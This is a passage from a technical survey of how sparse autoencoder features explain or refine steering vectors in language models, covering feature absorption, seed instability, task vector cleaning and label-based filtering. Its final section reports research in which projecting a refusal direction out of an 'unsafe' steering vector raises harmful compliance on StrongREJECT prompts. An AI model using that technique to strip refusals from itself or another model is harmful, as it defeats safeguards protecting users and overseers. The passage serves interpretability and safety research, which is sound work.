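One feature covers 9% of the steering vector, ten cover 50%, and all fifty cover 83%. Each extra feature helps mainly by diluting the irrelevant parts of the others, so a long list of features can mean that the vector is simple but the dictionary splits features too finely.

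### Feature absorption

Absorption, in which more specific features take over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, is harder to spot. In another Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. However, it doesn't activate on the word "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

Feature 1085 points only weakly along the probe's direction for S, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Chanin and colleagues found that switching off feature 1085 reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature. When they first removed the S direction from feature 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the feature labelled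 "short" was giving the model the information that the word starts with S.

Absorption happens because the training objective rewards an SAE for using few or small coefficients. With separate features for "starts with S" and "short", the word "short" needs two coefficients of 1. If the "short" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, a single coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, reconstructs the word equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a tiny SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

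Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the general features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

Absorption could distort the explanation of a steering vector quite badly. Suppose the vector is a difference in means for "starts with S", and the general feature activates on 40% of the positive examples while six word-specific features absorb the rest, 10% each. If we encode the examples before subtracting, and measure each coefficient by how much of the S direction it adds, the general feature gets 0.4 and each word feature gets 0.1. The total is right, but 60% of it comes from features with labels such as "the word *short*". A reader who deleted those features as accidents of vocabulary would delete most of the trait.

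A direct search would avoid this mistake. In the four-feature experiment, the general feature kept the correct direction but did not fire on some inputs where it should have. A search does not use firing patterns, so it would give the general feature a coefficient close to 1. It would not have this advantage with splitting, because the dictionary may no longer contain a general feature.

### List length in a 35-billion-parameter model

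In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Jia Qing Yap counts how many features it takes to cover a steering vector in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, using SAEs with 16,384 features. For each of five traits, Yap trained a linear probe to predict the trait from SAE coefficients, then added up the feature directions, each multiplied by its probe weight. Because the resulting vectors are sums of features, they have no reconstruction error and should be easy to explain in features.

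| Vector | Features for 50% of squared length | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 147 | 228 | 315 |
| Deference | 70 | 216 | 340 | 453 |
| Persistence | 77 | 227 | 339 | 439 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 257 | 403 | 529 |
| Tool use | 113 | 316 | 462 | 595 |

Yap calls the vectors extremely sparse because under 1% of the features cover half of each one. That is fair as a percentage, but a list of the top ten features covers less than half of even the most concentrated vector, and could cover as little as 4% of the tool-use vector.

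Splitting is only one possible reason for these numbers. Yap used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, so it tends to spread weight across features that fire together, whereas another method might choose only one of them. Yap also didn't compare these vectors with differences in means, which could be more or less concentrated. The percentages are only a rough guide to how concentrated the weights are, because shares of squared length add up exactly only when features are at right angles to each other, and more than 16,000 features can't all be at right angles in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Yap didn't look at which texts activate the features either, so even the 48 features for autonomy have no labels yet.

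### Covered length and covered effect

Covering 95% of a vector's squared length doesn't mean covering 95% of what it does. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i and cᵢ its coefficient, then for a small push

effect ≈ α Σ cᵢ (g · dᵢ)

where g is again the direction along which the behaviour measure rises fastest. A feature's share of the squared length depends on cᵢ², but its share of the effect depends on cᵢ times g · dᵢ. A large coefficient on a feature that the behaviour doesn't respond to uses up length and does nothing. Several small coefficients that all push the same way can matter more than anything in the top ten.

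Length is a poor guide to what a steering vector does, as Yap's vectors for tool use and risk calibration show. Both come from the same SAE at the same layer, with lengths of 23.8 and 22.5, and their probes predicted the two traits about equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795). Yap steered the model through 50 tasks in which it could ask the user for help or act by itself, for example by searching the web or running code. At the highest strength tested for tool use, the model took an average of 4.0 such actions per task, up from 0.3. The risk-calibration vector never raised this average. In its best condition, the model used no tools in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering.

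The paper calls the risk-calibration direction causally inert, which is too strong, since making a model stop acting is an effect. The vector even scored among the best at increasing autonomy, because the autonomy measure gives full marks to any run where the model doesn't ask the user for help, including runs where it does nothing. Still, the vector never produced the intended behaviour, and 83 features cover half of it, fewer than the 113 it took to cover half of a vector that did work as intended.

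These are comparisons between whole vectors. To learn which parts of a single vector matter, a researcher could steer with its top 10 features, then its top 50, then its top 200, and plot the behaviour alongside the covered length. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work in which a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, so a researcher could also choose features by those connections.

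The separate effects of two vectors can also fail completely to predict the effect of their sum. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steer a model well for one task, but whose sum steers it for an unrelated task. He also trained a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so the results don't show that they are common.

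### The same dictionary trained twice

An SAE's features depend on the random seed used to start its training, even when the data, model and settings are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in this seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

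Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features when their random seeds differ. Only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M. When they trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older ReLU design and a penalty on the size of coefficients were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

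The unshared features tended to have lower label scores, but some were still interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its label could predict with 86.5% accuracy when it fires. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fires on fragments of words, often in other languages.

Most of these SAEs reconstruct the output of a single MLP layer, the part of each transformer layer that contains its neurons, while steering vectors usually live in the residual stream. Residual-stream SAEs overlapped even less in GPT-2 and SmolLM but not in Pythia, so it's hard to say whether they generally overlap more or less than MLP SAEs. Many of the studies in this report use Gemma Scope, whose makers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Agreement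 between two Gemma Scope dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Longer training makes SAEs from different seeds agree more, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how long to train. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data. Agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, until the average feature had a cosine of 0.73 with its closest counterpart, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between two dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the value for random ones.

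The effect of the seed on steering shows up in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, the study that tried to repair the output of an astronomy model after displacing its detection mask. It trained 15 dictionaries with three sizes, three levels of sparsity and, for some settings, three seeds. From each it built a steering vector out of the features that fired much more under a correct mask than under a displaced one, then measured how much of the lost output the vector restored:

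| Steering vector, all at equal length | Lost output restored |
|---|---|
| 15 dictionaries, full range | 26.0 to 74.7% |
| 15 dictionaries, median | 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1 to 73.4% |
| Random direction | 13.4% |

Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries did worse than the difference in means. On these figures, the best dictionary did slightly better than principal component analysis, although the paper's own summary ranks it below. With size and sparsity fixed, three seeds gave 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5%. That 18.4-point range is larger than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference in means, so an experiment with one seed could have favored either method.

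The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error left 2.3% of variance unexplained and restored 53.5% of the output. The dictionary that steered best left 6.7% unexplained, which was worse than average, and nearly 90% of its features never fired. The exact numbers may not carry over from a model of galaxies to language models, but the variation between seeds is a good reason to use more than one SAE per dataset in experiments like the one on Qwen's refusal vector.

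*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It argues that researchers should treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and compare it with a serious alternative. For a steering vector, this would mean decomposing it with SAEs from several seeds and reporting how often each feature, or a close match, appears. A feature that appears in nine of ten decompositions is much better evidence than one that appears in a single decomposition with a large coefficient.

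### Can several explanations be right?

One reply is that a vector doesn't need a unique explanation, just as a street and a city can both be correct answers when someone asks where you live. Paulo and Belrose roughly agree. They regard an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up activation space, with categories that researchers can divide again, and reject the idea of a complete list of the features that a model "truly" uses. Chanin and colleagues also say that either one feature for L or separate features for its two cases may be more useful, depending on the context. They cite work in which a second SAE, trained on the features of the first, split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

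This reply works well for clean splits, and researchers can test whether it applies. If two lists describe the same vector at different levels of detail, each feature in the coarse list should be approximately a sum of features in the fine one, and the two reconstructed vectors should steer alike. The reply also explains part of the disagreement between seeds, because two dictionaries may each contain a different sample of the real structure, in which case both lists could be correct but incomplete.

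Differences in level of detail don't justify the explanation of refusal in terms of line breaks and chemistry, which is no coarser or finer than the chat SAE's, only less informative. They also don't account for absorption, where the label "starts with S" is wrong about the word "short" at any level of detail. Nor do they justify drawing conclusions from features missing from a list. If a list has no feature for deception, the dictionary may have none, it may have fifty small ones, or features with harmless-sounding labels may have absorbed it.

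### Nested dictionaries

If concepts form hierarchies, a dictionary could represent the hierarchy explicitly. In the example of words that start with S, a general feature that fired on every such word would have a coefficient of 1, and the six word-specific features would represent only what is specific to each word. A reader could stop at any useful level of detail and still keep most of the trait. Chanin and colleagues suggested borrowing from older statistical methods that impose a hierarchy on sparse codes.

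*Tree SAE* (2026) trains an SAE to learn hierarchies of features, and uses Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests to measure splitting and absorption. It also measures how similar each feature is to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, since high similarity suggests that several features carry the same information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets a concept occupy a small group of directions, where an ordinary SAE would have to use one. Its absorption tests on GPT-2 cover families of related concepts as well as first letters.

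Less absorption on tests like these is encouraging, but spelling is unusually easy to test because every word has exactly one first letter. Traits such as refusal and sycophancy have no agreed list of subtypes, so it's much harder to say when a general feature should have fired. SAEs trained on activation differences, as in Hiramatsu and colleagues' work, avoid some of these problems by changing the training data.

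### Returning to neurons

A more radical proposal is to use the output vectors of the model's MLP neurons as the dictionary instead of learning one. Each neuron adds its fixed output vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. These vectors don't depend on the random seed, training text or sparsity penalty used to learn a dictionary. But interpretability researchers largely gave up on neurons because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text.

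Shone and Dunlap (2026) revisited that decision in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They looked at what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

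Other recent work supports them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods.

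For explaining a steering vector, neurons have one clear advantage. In a standard transformer, the residual stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that the attention and MLP layers have added since. Subtracting averages therefore gives

v = Δ(initial vector) + Σ Δ(attention outputs) + Σ Δaⱼ wⱼ

where Δ means the average with the trait minus the average without it, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and wⱼ is its output vector. If both sets of examples end in the same token, the first term is zero. The neuron part is exact, with signed coefficients and no reconstruction error. Like encoding first and subtracting, this needs the original examples. Without them, one would have to search for coefficients again, and because a layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, many different combinations would reproduce the same vector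 perfectly.

The formula leaves the attention outputs unexplained, and the list of neurons may be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a LessWrong post by inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. For a difference in means, the list only has to include the neurons whose average activation changes with the trait. There could be far fewer of these, but a reader would still need a way to decide which ones matter for the behaviour.

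## Optimised and filtered decompositions

Researchers can find the features that matter for a behaviour by choosing them for their effect on it. They start with a rough decomposition, steer the model with it, and adjust the coefficients until the steering works. They can also remove or add features according to their labels. Several vectors made in these ways steer better than the originals. But a vector that steers better is a different edit, so its features describe the new edit and not necessarily the original.

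### Task vector cleaning

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) developed task vector cleaning in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They used 23 simple tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, verb tenses and translation, and worked mostly with Gemma 1 2B, a small Google model with 18 layers. Their prompts demonstrate a task with pairs such as "hot → cold, big → small", and the task vector is the average activation at the arrows. Adding this vector at the arrow in "fast →" makes the model more likely to answer "slow", even without examples in the prompt. The vectors worked best in the middle layers, so the team chose layer 12.

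Passing a task vector directly through an SAE activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction was noticeably worse at steering. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this partly to the input being unusual, since it is an average of many activations. The encoder bias that distorted the corrigibility list is a less likely cause here, because a task vector is an average with nothing subtracted, so it still contains the constant part that the bias is meant to cancel.

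Cleaning starts from this poor reconstruction and improves it:

1. Run the model on 16 prompts, each with 16 examples of the task, and average the layer-12 activations at the arrows. This gives the task vector v.
2. Pass v through the SAE's encoder to get starting coefficients c. (Encoding each activation first and then averaging worked about as well.)
3. Build the reconstructed vector from c and add it at the arrow in 24 prompts that contain no examples.
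4. Measure how badly the model predicts the correct answers, and add a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

   loss(c) = −log p(correct answers, given h + Dc) + λ|c|₁

5. Adjust c to lower this total and return to step 3. Stop when the number of active features has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

On Gemma 1 2B, this takes 100 to 200 rounds, or up to about 40 seconds. The team then evaluates the cleaned vector on 24 further pairs.

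### What the loss leaves out

The original vector v only sets the starting point for the optimisation. The loss has no term for the distance between Dc and v, so the optimisation can move Dc any distance from v if that reduces the task loss.

The gradient shows which features survive. Let g be the direction in activation space along which the log-probability of the correct answers rises fastest, and let dᵢ be the direction of feature i. For an active feature,

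∂loss/∂cᵢ = λ − g·dᵢ

If g·dᵢ is larger than λ, the coefficient grows until the benefit of increasing it further has fallen to λ. If g·dᵢ is smaller, the coefficient shrinks, and the feature disappears if g·dᵢ stays below λ. These changes don't depend on how much of the feature the original vector contained.

Suppose only the second coordinate of the vector (3, 1) from the first section helps with the task. Cleaning would remove the 3, which is penalised without helping, and might raise the 1 to 4. The result, (0, 4), has four times the original's effect and a cosine of only 0.32 with it. A reader who took (0, 4) as the explanation of (3, 1) would identify the useful coordinate but overestimate its size and miss the 3, which makes up most of the original vector.

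The method also can't use negative coefficients. The decoder in the paper is

W_dec (c ⊙ H(c − θ)) + b_dec

where θ holds a threshold for each feature, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and H is 1 for coefficients above their thresholds and 0 for those below. The optimiser may push a coefficient below zero, but the decoder then multiplies it by zero. This matters less for representing an average of activations than for representing a difference, because an SAE's features are never negative on an activation in the first place. It does limit the edits that cleaning can find. If the best way to get antonyms were partly to suppress a competing habit, such as repeating the input word, the method could not subtract the feature for that habit.

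The threshold has another consequence. H is flat on both sides of it, so a feature below its threshold gets no push from the task loss. On the formula as written, a feature that the encoder missed at the start can't come in later, and cleaning can only shorten and reweight the encoder's list. The original vector therefore does contribute something lasting, which is the shortlist. (If the code follows the formula exactly, every cleaned vector also includes b_dec, the decoder's constant offset, which belongs to no feature.)

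An earlier account of the method, the August 2024 post *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, says that cleaning can be seen as a form of fine-tuning and rates its faithfulness to the original task vector as "low". It also reports that the method failed when the coefficients started from random values, which fits the idea that the shortlist matters.

### How well the cleaned vectors work

Cleaning does well when judged by task loss. It consistently removed 50 to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect, across the SAEs that Kharlapenko and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. SAEs with more features active per token gave better results. On Gemma 1 2B, cleaned vectors matched the originals up to layer 14, but not in the last few layers.

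The main alternative to cleaning was gradient pursuit, the greedy search that approximates v directly. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the two across all tasks and five settings of the penalty λ, scoring each by how much it reduced the loss relative to the original vector. Cleaning nearly always beat gradient pursuit, which rarely improved on the original vector.

The comparison favours cleaning, which minimises the same kind of loss that the comparison uses as its score, while gradient pursuit only approximates v, without using the task. The separate evaluation pairs rule out memorised answers, but they don't remove this advantage. None of the baselines was optimised for the task. A vector trained on the same 24 pairs without any features would show how much of the improvement comes from training alone.

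Gradient pursuit also had a handicap that has little to do with the task. In Phi-3 Mini, where the team first tried the method, the largest 30 or so features in some task vectors were dense, meaning that they fire on a large share of all text. A search for the closest approximation picks these features first, because they make up most of the vector's length. A commenter on *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* suggested a stronger baseline: take the average for prompts in the same format but with random pairs, and subtract it from the task vector. Whatever comes from the arrow and the format would then largely cancel, and gradient pursuit could spend its few features on the task. (The result would be a short difference vector, so anyone who wanted to use the encoder would have to encode the prompts before subtracting.)

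Cleaned vectors sometimes worked where the originals didn't. In Phi-3 Mini, they worked at much earlier layers than the originals. In Gemma 1 2B, vectors collected at the answer tokens usually did nothing when added back at an answer token, but often worked after cleaning. A cleaned vector for translating single English words into Spanish also helped more with whole sentences, with a loss of 14.68 compared with 18.125 for the original. Because these improvements are changes in behaviour, they are evidence against treating the cleaned vector as a description of the original. If the original has no effect at some position and the cleaned vector does, the cleaned vector's features explain an effect that the original doesn't have.

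The post argues that cleaning is more than arbitrary fine-tuning. The researchers inserted a cleaned task vector at layer 4 of Phi-3 and examined the resulting vector at layer 18. It shared many features with an ordinary layer-18 task vector and gave more relative weight to the task-related ones. The post lists the top 25 features before and after, and 15 appear in both lists. One feature that the post associates with antonyms rose from 24th to 14th, if the lists are in order of strength, but another dropped out. So the cleaned vector seems to activate many of the features that the model normally uses for the task, though a fair number differ.

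### A better edit, a useful list or a faithful account

People who adjust a decomposition can achieve three different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

- **A better edit.** The new vector produces more of the behaviour, or fewer side effects, on prompts that played no part in making it. The labels could all be wrong and this would still hold.
- **A useful list of features.** The features affect the behaviour when a researcher uses them one at a time, and they are active when the model does the same thing without steering. The original vector may have been no more than a good place to look for them.
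- **A faithful account of the original.** The features explain what v does, in the amounts in which v contains them.

Cleaning clearly achieves the first by its own measure, and there is good evidence for the second. The third needs experiments on v itself. Let S be the set of features that survive cleaning, and let cᵢ be their coefficients *before* cleaning. A researcher could steer with the survivors at their old strengths, and then with the original vector minus the survivors:

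Σ cᵢdᵢ over S, and v − Σ cᵢdᵢ over S

If the first keeps most of v's effect and the second loses most of it, the surviving features explain much of the original vector. If the first does little, the cleaned vector works because the optimiser made the features stronger. Both tests need only coefficients the encoder has already supplied, but any errors in those coefficients will affect the results.

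*Extracting SAE task features for ICL* proposes a different check: picking the interpretable features by hand, tuning only their weights, and seeing how low the loss goes. That would test whether these features are enough for the task. There is some reason to doubt that they are. Cleaning cut a typical Phi-3 vector from about 100 features to between 8 and 15, but a few of the remaining features were still dense, and removing them significantly hurt performance. The post's list of task-related features therefore doesn't fully account for even the cleaned vector.

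It also warns of a known illusion in experiments of this kind, where an edit changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Low loss and sensible labels don't rule this out. Evidence about what the features do in unsteered text helps more.

### Are task-execution features real?

Kharlapenko and colleagues call the most important remaining features task-execution features. They fire on natural examples of the task, most strongly on the token just before the model has to complete it. In the phrase "hot and cold", the antonym feature fires on "and". A feature for translating into English fires just before the translation in text such as "joie de vivre (joy of life)". In the prompts with arrows, 89.8% of the features' total activation falls on the arrows, 6.5% on the answers, and most of the rest on the inputs.

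None of this follows from the optimisation. The SAE learned the features from general web text, and the cleaning loss has no term for where they fire. If the method had merely found 10 features whose directions can force the right answers, we would have no reason to expect those features to fire at the right moment in ordinary sentences.

The team also steered with single features, adding each one at the arrow with a strength of 15 on 32 random pairs from each task. Most of the features in their main chart help with one task and have little effect on unrelated ones. Tasks that translate from English are an understandable exception because they share a general feature for switching into a foreign language. Their cleaned vectors combine this feature with others that fire on foreign text, which may specify the language.

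The chart makes this pattern look tidier than it is. Each score starts as the steered loss divided by the unsteered loss, with anything above 1 cut to 1, so a feature that makes a task much worse looks the same as one that does nothing. Kharlapenko and colleagues then rescaled the scores for each task to run from 0 to 1, set scores below 0.2 to zero, and left out features with weak effects on every task. After this rescaling, every task has a feature with the top score, however small its effect. They also publish the chart without the rescaling and cutting. They say a task vector usually contains only a few features that help with its own task, and the others have weaker and less specific effects.

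The harm to other tasks is what we would expect from a feature that starts a particular task. If a feature steers the model towards an antonym, the model should do badly when the task is to name a capital city. In the earlier post, a feature for the wrong task often raised the loss several times over, so the description "leaves other tasks alone" is slightly wrong.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on each feature for its task. They took prompts with 32 examples, subtracted one feature at every arrow, and measured accuracy. For each feature, they used a strength that lowered accuracy by at least 0.1 on at least one task. Subtracting some features mainly damaged their own task, but the effects were much less specific than in the first experiment, and subtracting features unrelated to any one task also had substantial effects. Some general damage is unsurprising,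 because these tests involve larger disturbances at many positions. Still, the evidence that the model depends on each feature for its task is weaker than the earlier evidence that the feature can start it. They conclude that steering experiments may not be enough.

They therefore traced where the execution features come from. At layer 11 they found task-detection features, with 96.8% of their activation on the answers in the examples. With attention patterns held fixed, removing a detection feature substantially reduced the activation of the matching execution feature at layer 12. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. For most tasks, the execution features appear to be part of how the model handles an ordinary prompt with examples, without a steering vector. This is better evidence that the list of features is useful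 than any steering score.

The names of the features can be misleading. The feature for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, for instance, fires most strongly on tokens after which a past-tense verb is likely, not on pairs of present and past forms, so "a past-tense verb comes next" would be a better label. A reader who learned only that a vector contains "the past-tense task" would expect it to act on verbs in the prompt, which may be wrong. Another feature, which the paper labels as predicting a person's occupation, also helps with other tasks that start from a person's name.

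Simple tasks also suit the method especially well because every prompt has one right answer and the loss is easy to define, whereas sycophancy has no such answer. In *sae features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, the search that failed to reproduce sycophantic steering in Gemma used only the vector's geometry. A researcher could clean such a vector by writing sycophantic replies and training the coefficients to make those replies likely. The surviving features would then depend on both the vector and the researcher's idea of how a sycophant writes.

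### Amplifying features that separate the examples

Other methods keep the original vector and use features to correct it. Researchers often call this denoising, on the theory that a difference in means contains both the desired concept and incidental patterns from the dataset.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, choose features by how well they separate examples with the concept from examples without it, and don't use the features' labels. They divide the difference between a feature's two average activations by its variance, keep the k features with the highest scores, and multiply their activations by a number m between 10 and 100. They leave all other features unchanged and add the SAE's reconstruction error back. Then they compute a difference in means or train a linear probe on the modified activations.

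The method removes nothing. If K is the set of chosen features and Δaⱼ is the difference in feature j's average activation, the new difference in means works out as

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ Δaⱼdⱼ, summed over K

So v′ is the original vector plus a large extra amount of the chosen features. The "noise" is all still there, but it makes up a smaller share of the total, and how much smaller depends heavily on m. Suppose the chosen features together contribute a component with a tenth of v's length, at right angles to the rest of v. With m = 10, that component makes up half of the new vector's squared length, and v′ has a cosine of 0.77 with v. With m = 100, at the upper end of the range, it makes up 99% and the cosine is 0.20, so the correction largely replaces the original vector.

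Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts with 50 prompts each. Their success rate is the rise in the share of outputs showing the concept compared with the unsteered model, so it can be negative. These are the results for differences in means, in percentage points, before and after the change:

| Concept | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 → 24 | 0 → 2 |
| Corrigibility | 28 → 30 | 6 → 8 |
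| Short-term reward | 12 → 18 | 10 → 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 → 44 | 12 → 12 |
| Left-leaning political text | 20 → 36 | 16 → 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 → 2 | 10 → 8 |

With 50 prompts, one answer changes the score by two percentage points. The gains on Llama range from one answer to eight, and the results on Gemma range from a loss of one answer to a gain of two. The probes did somewhat better, and their largest gain on Gemma was from 10 to 24, for short-term reward. On Llama, the researchers tried seven values of k, five of m and a range of steering strengths. The paper lists one set of examples for making the vectors and one for testing them, but no separate set for choosing these settings. If the researchers chose the best settings on the test prompts, that could explain some of the smaller gains.

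As a control, Zhao and colleagues amplified the features outside the chosen set. For three concepts, steering generally got worse as the amplification increased, which suggests that the gains depend on which features are amplified. In some cases, though, steering remained about as good. They suggest that an SAE may spread a concept over many features, so that some relevant ones end up in the "noisy" set. This is plausible, given feature splitting, but if so, being outside the chosen set is poor evidence that a feature is noise.

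The method isn't designed to give a readable list either. On Llama, k went as high as 50,000 out of 131,072 features. It is best judged by whether it improves the edit, and the evidence for that is encouraging on Llama but limited on Gemma.

### Removing and adding features by label

Wang, Wu and colleagues do rely on labels in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025). They wanted good steering vectors from small datasets, and made theirs from 50 pairs of multiple-choice answers for each of five behaviours. They used layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and an SAE with about 65,000 features.

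They encode the examples first, subtract, and keep the features with positive differences. GPT-4o-mini then reads a description of each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the behaviour. On average it rejected 104 features per behaviour and accepted 7.6. To find relevant features that the small dataset missed, the researchers compare the text of every other label with the accepted and rejected labels, take the closest matches to the accepted ones, and have them checked again. This adds 10.4 features on average. The final vector is

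v′ = α₁v − α₂v_noise + α₃v_useful

where v_noise combines the rejected features, v_useful averages the added ones, and the researchers tune the three strengths for each behaviour.

The average success rate on 50 open-ended questions per behaviour rose from 45.6% with the original vectors to 56.4%. Without steering it was 37.6%. Subtracting the rejected features alone gave 49.2%, and adding the new features alone gave 52.8%. The larger part of the improvement thus came from features that the dataset hadn't activated, which therefore can't explain how the original vectors worked.

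The subtraction is also less of a clean-up than it sounds, because it doesn't remove the rejected features in the amounts in which v contains them. Wang and colleagues weight each feature in v_noise by its average activation on the positive examples alone, not by the difference between the two sets, and then scale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose there are two rejected features:

| Rejected feature | Average on positive examples | Average on negative examples | Coefficient in v | Weight in v_noise |
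|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Video games | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

With α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 10, the values used for sycophancy, the new vector contains −6.6 of the punctuation feature and +4.1 of the video-game feature. The original vector, at the same strength, contained 2.5 and 5. The subtraction therefore reversed the sign of the punctuation feature and left most of the video-game feature in place. Removing both exactly would require subtracting each rejected feature times its own coefficient in v.

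The feature labels are a weak point. Feature 40561, labelled "expressions of agreement or affirmation in conversations", counts as relevant to both sycophancy and corrigibility. Adding a general tendency to say yes could raise both scores without making the model more sycophantic or corrigible in any deeper sense, since the corrigibility questions test whether it consents to changes. GPT-4o-mini rejected a feature for expressions of gratitude as noise for sycophancy, which is debatable. For hallucination, the accepted features fire on text about falsehood and misinformation. A model can recognise such text without producing misinformation, and hallucination did have the lowest success rate of the five, at 18%, up from 10% with the original vector.

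GPT-4o-mini also scored the final answers, so any quirks in how it classifies sycophancy could affect both the choice of features and the measured success. Wang and colleagues vary the number of features, the strengths and the size of the dataset, and the improvement mostly persists. On corrigibility, for example, none of 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃ did worse than the original vector's 86%. But they report no test that replaces the chosen features with random ones, or with features that GPT-4o-mini had rejected, at the same strength. Without such a test, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from tuning two extra strengths for each behaviour.

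Other findings also give reason to distrust filtering by label when the aim is to explain a vector. Conmy and Nanda found that the wedding vector needed subtracted features that nobody would have chosen from their labels. In the spelling experiments on feature absorption, the feature labelled "short" carried information about the first letter. Filters like this one would probably discard such features as noise, and the remaining list would look more convincing without them.

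### Steering Vector Dissection

Steering Vector Dissection, a September 2026 method from Hiramatsu and colleagues, comes closest to explaining the original vector because it uses the decomposition to predict something about that vector and then tests the prediction.

For the "unsafe" vector, the researchers sampled 8,192 question-and-answer pairs for each side. They trained SAEs with only 16 features on the activation differences, and about four features are active on a typical difference. GPT-5.4 labelled each feature from its steering effects on ten general instructions, and the researchers then scored the labels on 128 others.

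In every combination of model and layer, at least one of the 16 features seemed to represent rejection. Some made the model call the request illegal, and others made it give a vague answer without the requested details. Since the SAE's coefficients can't be negative, a rejection feature that is active in the unsafe vector pushes the model towards refusing. That would explain why adding the vector often failed to make the model comply.

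Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this by projecting the rejection direction u out of the unsafe vector v, rescaling the result to length 1 and steering with it at the same strength as before. Where there were several rejection features, they chose one on a fifth of the StrongREJECT prompts and reported results on the rest. Higher scores mean more harmful compliance. The last column repeats the experiment with SAEs trained from a different random seed:

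| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Rejection removed | Rejection removed, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 | 0.373 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 | no rejection feature found |

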